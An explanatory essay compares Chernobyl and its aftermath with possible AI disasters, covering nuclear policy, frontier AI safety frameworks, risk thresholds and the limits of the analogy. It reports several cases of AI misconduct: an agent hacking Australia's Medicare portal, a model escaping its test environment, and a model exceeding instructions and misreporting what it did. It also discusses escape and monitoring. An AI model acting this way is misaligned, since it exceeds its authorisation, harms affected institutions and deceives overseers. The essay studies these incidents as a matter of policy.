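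In chapter 12 of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use Chernobyl as an example of officials not believing at first that a disaster was under way. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) recounts that the Soviet authorities waited 36 hours to tell local residents. They admitted the accident publicly on 28 April, when Swedish monitors had already picked up the radiation. The fallout had reached instruments that the Soviet government did not control, but an AI that escaped a company's control might produce no such outside evidence until it did something conspicuous.

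### The case for preparing in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments need a plan before the disaster comes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Similarly, politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if people in government had the proposal ready. The example is uncomfortable because it also shows how easily a prepared group can use a shock to get something it does not justify.

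The nuclear agreements that followed Chernobyl are a better precedent. In September 1986, five months after the accident, governments adopted two conventions. One required them to notify other countries of accidents that could affect them, and the other dealt with help in an emergency. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects by 1985, so the negotiators had existing texts to work from.

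Preparation also matters because engineers may not be able to find out what went wrong with an AI. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced it to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. An AI company whose model misbehaves usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares think the companies are therefore too far from a working method to learn much from a disaster. If they are right, governments could not count on a technical fix afterwards and would need to decide beforehand when to stop development.

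### What Chernobyl changed

Existing reactors became safer after Chernobyl. Engineers upgraded the remaining RBMKs, and in 1989 the companies that run nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants. But CNAS cites an estimate that countries became more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after the accident. In Finland, the share of people with a favourable view of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 percent.

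Makarin and colleagues tried to measure the slowdown and its effects. They compared the yearly growth in operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries that have had nuclear power. Growth fell by 0.3 reactors per country per year overall, and by 0.7 in the 15 democracies. In the other countries, the simplest comparison showed no fall, but a fall of about 0.3 appeared when they adjusted for national income or long-term trends. They multiplied the overall fall of 0.3 by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing plants.

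They then used satellite measurements to estimate how much cleaner a city's air became after a nuclear plant opened nearby. They calculated that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life by reducing air pollution, so the missing plants would have saved about 318 million. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking this figure literally, partly because their pollution data start in 2001. They also could not quantify the meltdowns that might have happened at the missing plants.

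The figure of 389 probably overstates Chernobyl's own effect. It is based on the assumptions that reactor numbers would otherwise have kept growing as before and that the accident caused the whole difference. Reactors take many years to build, and American utilities had stopped ordering new ones in the late 1970s, so growth in the United States would have slowed anyway. CNAS also cites an estimate linking the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. But the harm to health does not depend on the exact number. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra early deaths a year.

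Makarin and colleagues also studied who made use of the public's fear. Donations from fossil-fuel companies to American politicians rose by about 40 percent in the 1986 election cycle. After the accident, but not before it, members of Congress were less likely to vote for nuclear power when they received more of this money, especially in close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to give more speeches against nuclear power than their colleagues. The money may not have changed votes, since companies may have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. But the findings fit the case for preparation, because coal and oil interests had opposed nuclear power for decades and were ready when the accident happened.

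The aftermath of Chernobyl therefore partly supports both predictions about an AI Chernobyl. Governments did adopt useful rules, and the industry did suffer. Some of the results also made safety worse. Democracies built fewer reactors and kept old ones running longer, and Makarin and colleagues found that older reactors have more accidents. People who think superintelligence would kill everyone would consider a sharp slowdown in AI the right result even if it had serious drawbacks. But the nuclear slowdown was much stronger in democracies than elsewhere. A similar reaction to AI would leave other countries free to continue. CNAS fears this outcome, and it would also defeat the purpose of Russell's company head.

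### The breach of the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 gave governments a warning with almost no harm. On 19 June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. It was an internal version without the usual safeguards. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on official emails, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregate figures on health spending. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

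OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It told the government on 10 September by emailing an address for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

Many Australians read the breach as a warning. The Nightly's *'Science fiction': Experts warn AI regulation 'urgent'* (2026) reports calls for quick regulation after what it describes as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech to the United Nations (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) says these include considering compulsory reporting of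 AI safety incidents within a set time, and options for a new offence of failing to prevent one. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", with legislation to follow in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

This counts against the company head's belief that only a Chernobyl-scale disaster can bring regulation, and somewhat against Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote in 2025 that the world had met earlier warnings with "a collective shrug". But by early December Australia had plans but no new laws. None of the leading AI companies is based there, so the country can punish a breach more easily than it can slow the race between them.

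The planned reporting rule resembles the 1986 notification convention. In both cases, governments had learned late of something that affected them and wanted to be told sooner next time. The rule helps only with incidents that a company notices, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice this one.

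## How far AI can be compared with nuclear power

In January 2025, Yudkowsky argued in a social-media thread that AI companies fall short even of the safety standard at Chernobyl. The plant had written operating limits, and its staff monitored the reactor constantly. Physicists knew the mechanism that could destroy it, and the managers accepted that accidents could happen. AI companies have since changed their practices, and at the end of 2026 some of his criticisms fit them better than others.

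### Safety practice at Chernobyl and at AI companies

Chernobyl's most important operating limit was the minimum reserve of control rods. If the operators had kept to it, pressing the shutdown button would probably not have destroyed the reactor. But the rulebook was incomplete, because it did not forbid running the reactor at very low power.

AI companies now have written rules too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose policies contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as skill at hacking, at which the company promises extra precautions. Most of the policies put little emphasis on numerical test scores.

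OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold before releasing it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

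In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

The reserve rule at Chernobyl was stricter, because it required the operators to shut the reactor down at 15 rods regardless of anyone's judgment. When a model crosses OpenAI's threshold, the company has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. If it judges wrongly, it could cause a disaster even while following the framework exactly. Yudkowsky's criticism therefore still applies to written limits.

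His point about monitoring is weaker, because it overstates how well Chernobyl was monitored. The operators had no current reading of the rod reserve, the figure they most needed. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes how it monitors models from training to release, and borrows the nuclear industry's term "defense in depth" for its layers of protection. But the company took almost two months to notice that an agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

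AI differs most from nuclear power in how well people understand the way a failure would happen. Reactor physicists could calculate how removing rods or losing water would change the reaction, even though Chernobyl's designers got one crucial calculation wrong. Nobody can make equivalent calculations for an AI model. OpenAI comes close to conceding this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI thinks companies should have to document safety in a structured way before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. But it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level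 of ability brings new complexity.

Yudkowsky's point about managers fits OpenAI less well than it did in January 2025. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower development, according to the Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Later that month OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model could go beyond a user's instructions and misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).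 In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Managers who cancel a product at the last minute evidently believe something could go wrong, but cancelling a release prevents only the accidents that would have followed it. The models that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were both running inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something closer to an operating limit. In a post on 29 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). At each agreed level, every company would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model.

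The proposal does not specify where the first level lies or how a company would pass the check. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that it also leaves open who would verify the result. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one way to decide when a model has reached a level. Perplexity measures ability, much as a power gauge measures a reactor's output, and a limit on either protects people only if someone knows what level is dangerous.

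### Acceptable risk in numbers

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, compare AI companies with the best nuclear practice rather than with Chernobyl. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most one death a year per 10,000 people, about the risk people accept in ordinary life, and that designers should aim for a rate at least a thousand times lower. Engineers also grade safety systems on four levels by how often they may fail when needed, and the strictest level allows no more than one failure in 10,000 times.

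AI companies promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but Khlaaf and Myers West object that the companies do not define the term or state how small the probability has to be. OpenAI has since set thresholds for the amount of harm, but not for its probability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers cases in which a model could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

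Khlaaf and Myers West also care about who chooses the threshold. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and society should decide how much risk to accept, but AI companies do both. Their use of the term "safety case" also hides this problem. In nuclear engineering, a safety case has to show that a system meets an existing target, while Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set the target.

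Although they disagree with Yudkowsky about almost everything else, they agree with him that AI companies' rules do not show that their models are safe. They regard extinction by AI as speculation, and accuse AI companies and safety groups of using it, along with talk of an arms race with China, to justify dropping established safety standards and hurrying AI into defence and critical infrastructure.

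Nuclear engineers lacked good estimates of risk at first, however. According to *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a 1973 US government report set out the principle of defence in depth without estimating how likely accidents were. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the chances of core damage, a radiation release, and illness or death among the public. The study relied on uncertain equipment data and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts, and the US nuclear regulator moved away from it in 1979.

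A reliable risk estimate depends on knowing how a system can fail. Nuclear engineers could at least study the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI companies have little comparable data about how a new model might cause a disaster, so a precise figure today could give false confidence. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that companies should assess a model for one particular use, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design. That is sensible for a model that helps an army choose targets, but less helpful for one that escapes during testing, before anyone has decided what to use it for.

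AI companies are also putting pressure on nuclear standards. Guerra and Khlaaf report that the companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. They argue that this demand is pushing regulators to reconsider two old principles of radiation safety: that even a small dose carries some risk, and that plants should keep doses as low as they reasonably can.

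### Differences between AI and reactors

Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics. Both can do irreversible harm on a huge scale. But fission needs complicated plants and rare materials such as uranium, which a government can guard. AI looks more dangerous because once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, anyone can copy them cheaply, and a government cannot recall them from thousands of computers.

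The usual reply is that training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce and come from a small group of suppliers, so governments could control them roughly as they control uranium. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that supporters of this idea accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that controlling them does little good after someone has released a model's weights. The reply is therefore stronger for the next generation of models than for those already in circulation.

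Another objection to the comparison is that private companies lead AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and reactors. But the United States opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 and then regulated them. State control also did not guarantee safety, since the Soviet state both ran Chernobyl and supervised it badly. Private ownership makes AI more dangerous mainly because competing companies have a reason to hurry. It could also make AI easier to regulate, because a government may find it easier to punish a company than to admit its own mistakes.

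AI also has many more uses than a reactor, most of them harmless. That makes it look safer, since a failure in a translation program has little in common with a meltdown. But the variety makes rules harder to write, because the same AI model can write a poem or break into a computer network, while Chernobyl's operators needed limits for one machine doing one job. Governments would also find a general-purpose technology much harder to give up than one way of making electricity.

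A reactor does not plan against its operators, whereas OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its agents went beyond their intended boundaries despite controls. This difference makes AI look more dangerous than a reactor, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's use of Chernobyl because he thinks a superintelligence would be harder to control than any reactor. It also weakens the view that ordinary nuclear safety methods would be enough, since those methods guard against faults and mistakes in a machine that has no aims of its own.

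A reactor accident has a location. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders, but the Soviet authorities knew which towns to evacuate. An AI that copied itself to other computers might have no single place to contain. If it has not spread this way, the company running it can switch off or replace every copy, and nobody has to abandon a city afterwards. The company can also test how a model fails thousands of times, far more often than anyone could by destroying reactors. How much this helps depends on whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests and whether the test environment can contain it.

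### Weapons and accidents

Many comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons, and these need different evidence from comparisons with Chernobyl. A commenter on an online forum wrote in 2019 that an accident like Chernobyl seemed the better comparison, because countries build nuclear weapons to use or threaten to use them, while people who work on AI alignment mostly worry about accidents that nobody wants. The commenter also saw nothing in AI like mutually assured destruction, in which each side holds back because an attack would destroy both.

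Others in the discussion defended the comparison with weapons, arguing that AI developers might race despite the dangers, as countries did to build the bomb. The commenter replied that a race for cheap nuclear energy would fit just as well. Each side might fear losing, but it should still prefer a rival's success to its own catastrophic accident. This is true if both sides see the danger clearly, but a company that thinks its own AI is safe, or trusts its rivals less than itself, will keep racing. Another participant pointed out that nuclear weapons and nuclear power are hard to separate, because a country that wants a bomb can claim to want only electricity.

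Comparisons with weapons can also distort how people think about the danger. In 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Stanford researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. They prefer a comparison with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far away. They think AI is already causing damage that spreads in a similarly uncertain way, through disinformation, political polarisation and fake media.

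The signatories claimed only that AI deserved similar priority, not that it would act like a bomb, so "equating" is a little unfair. But the warning is useful, and it also applies to Chernobyl. As a story about fallout, illness and lost trust, the accident fits Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's picture of gradual disruption quite well. Yudkowsky and Soares use it as a story about a threshold, which is close to all-or-nothing. If AI does have such a threshold, people who expect gradual disruption would be unprepared for it.

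Hatz's review is the broadest survey of how researchers use these comparisons. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for works in English that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI, then checked their reference lists for more. She chose 43, leaving out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, or without making recommendations. The review is a good guide to how people use the comparison but a poor test of whether the comparison works, because her criteria would exclude a paper that rejected it and recommended nothing.

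The works comparing AI with nuclear technology fall into four groups: the early history of nuclear technology, international security, international agreements, and national safety rules. The last group is fairly new and is the closest to Chernobyl because it draws on the regulation of nuclear power. Works in this group recommend a strong outside regulator, reporting of accidents and near misses, and a requirement that developers prove that risks stay below a set level.

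The researchers Hatz reviewed say that both technologies can transform society, came from scientific breakthroughs, have military importance and can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes. They also list many of the differences already described, and add that AI is developing faster and that governments agreed about the dangers of the bomb after Hiroshima but do not agree about those of AI.

Hatz's main finding is that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ greatly. It can supply concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutually assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries deter one another from seizing control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. In theory this answers the forum commenter's doubt, but nobody knows whether such threats would work. A comparison can also make bold ideas easier to take seriously,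 since governments in the 1940s seriously discussed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control.

The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in part because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. A plan for AI that favours one country could fail for the same reason. This lesson applies whether or not AI resembles uranium, because it depends on how governments behave.

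Some lessons from Chernobyl don't depend on AI behaving like a reactor. For example, the shutdown rods had a known flaw that was left unrepaired, which is a reason to give someone outside an AI company the power to force repairs. But the lesson about thin margins applies only if AI has a narrow threshold with runaway growth beyond it.
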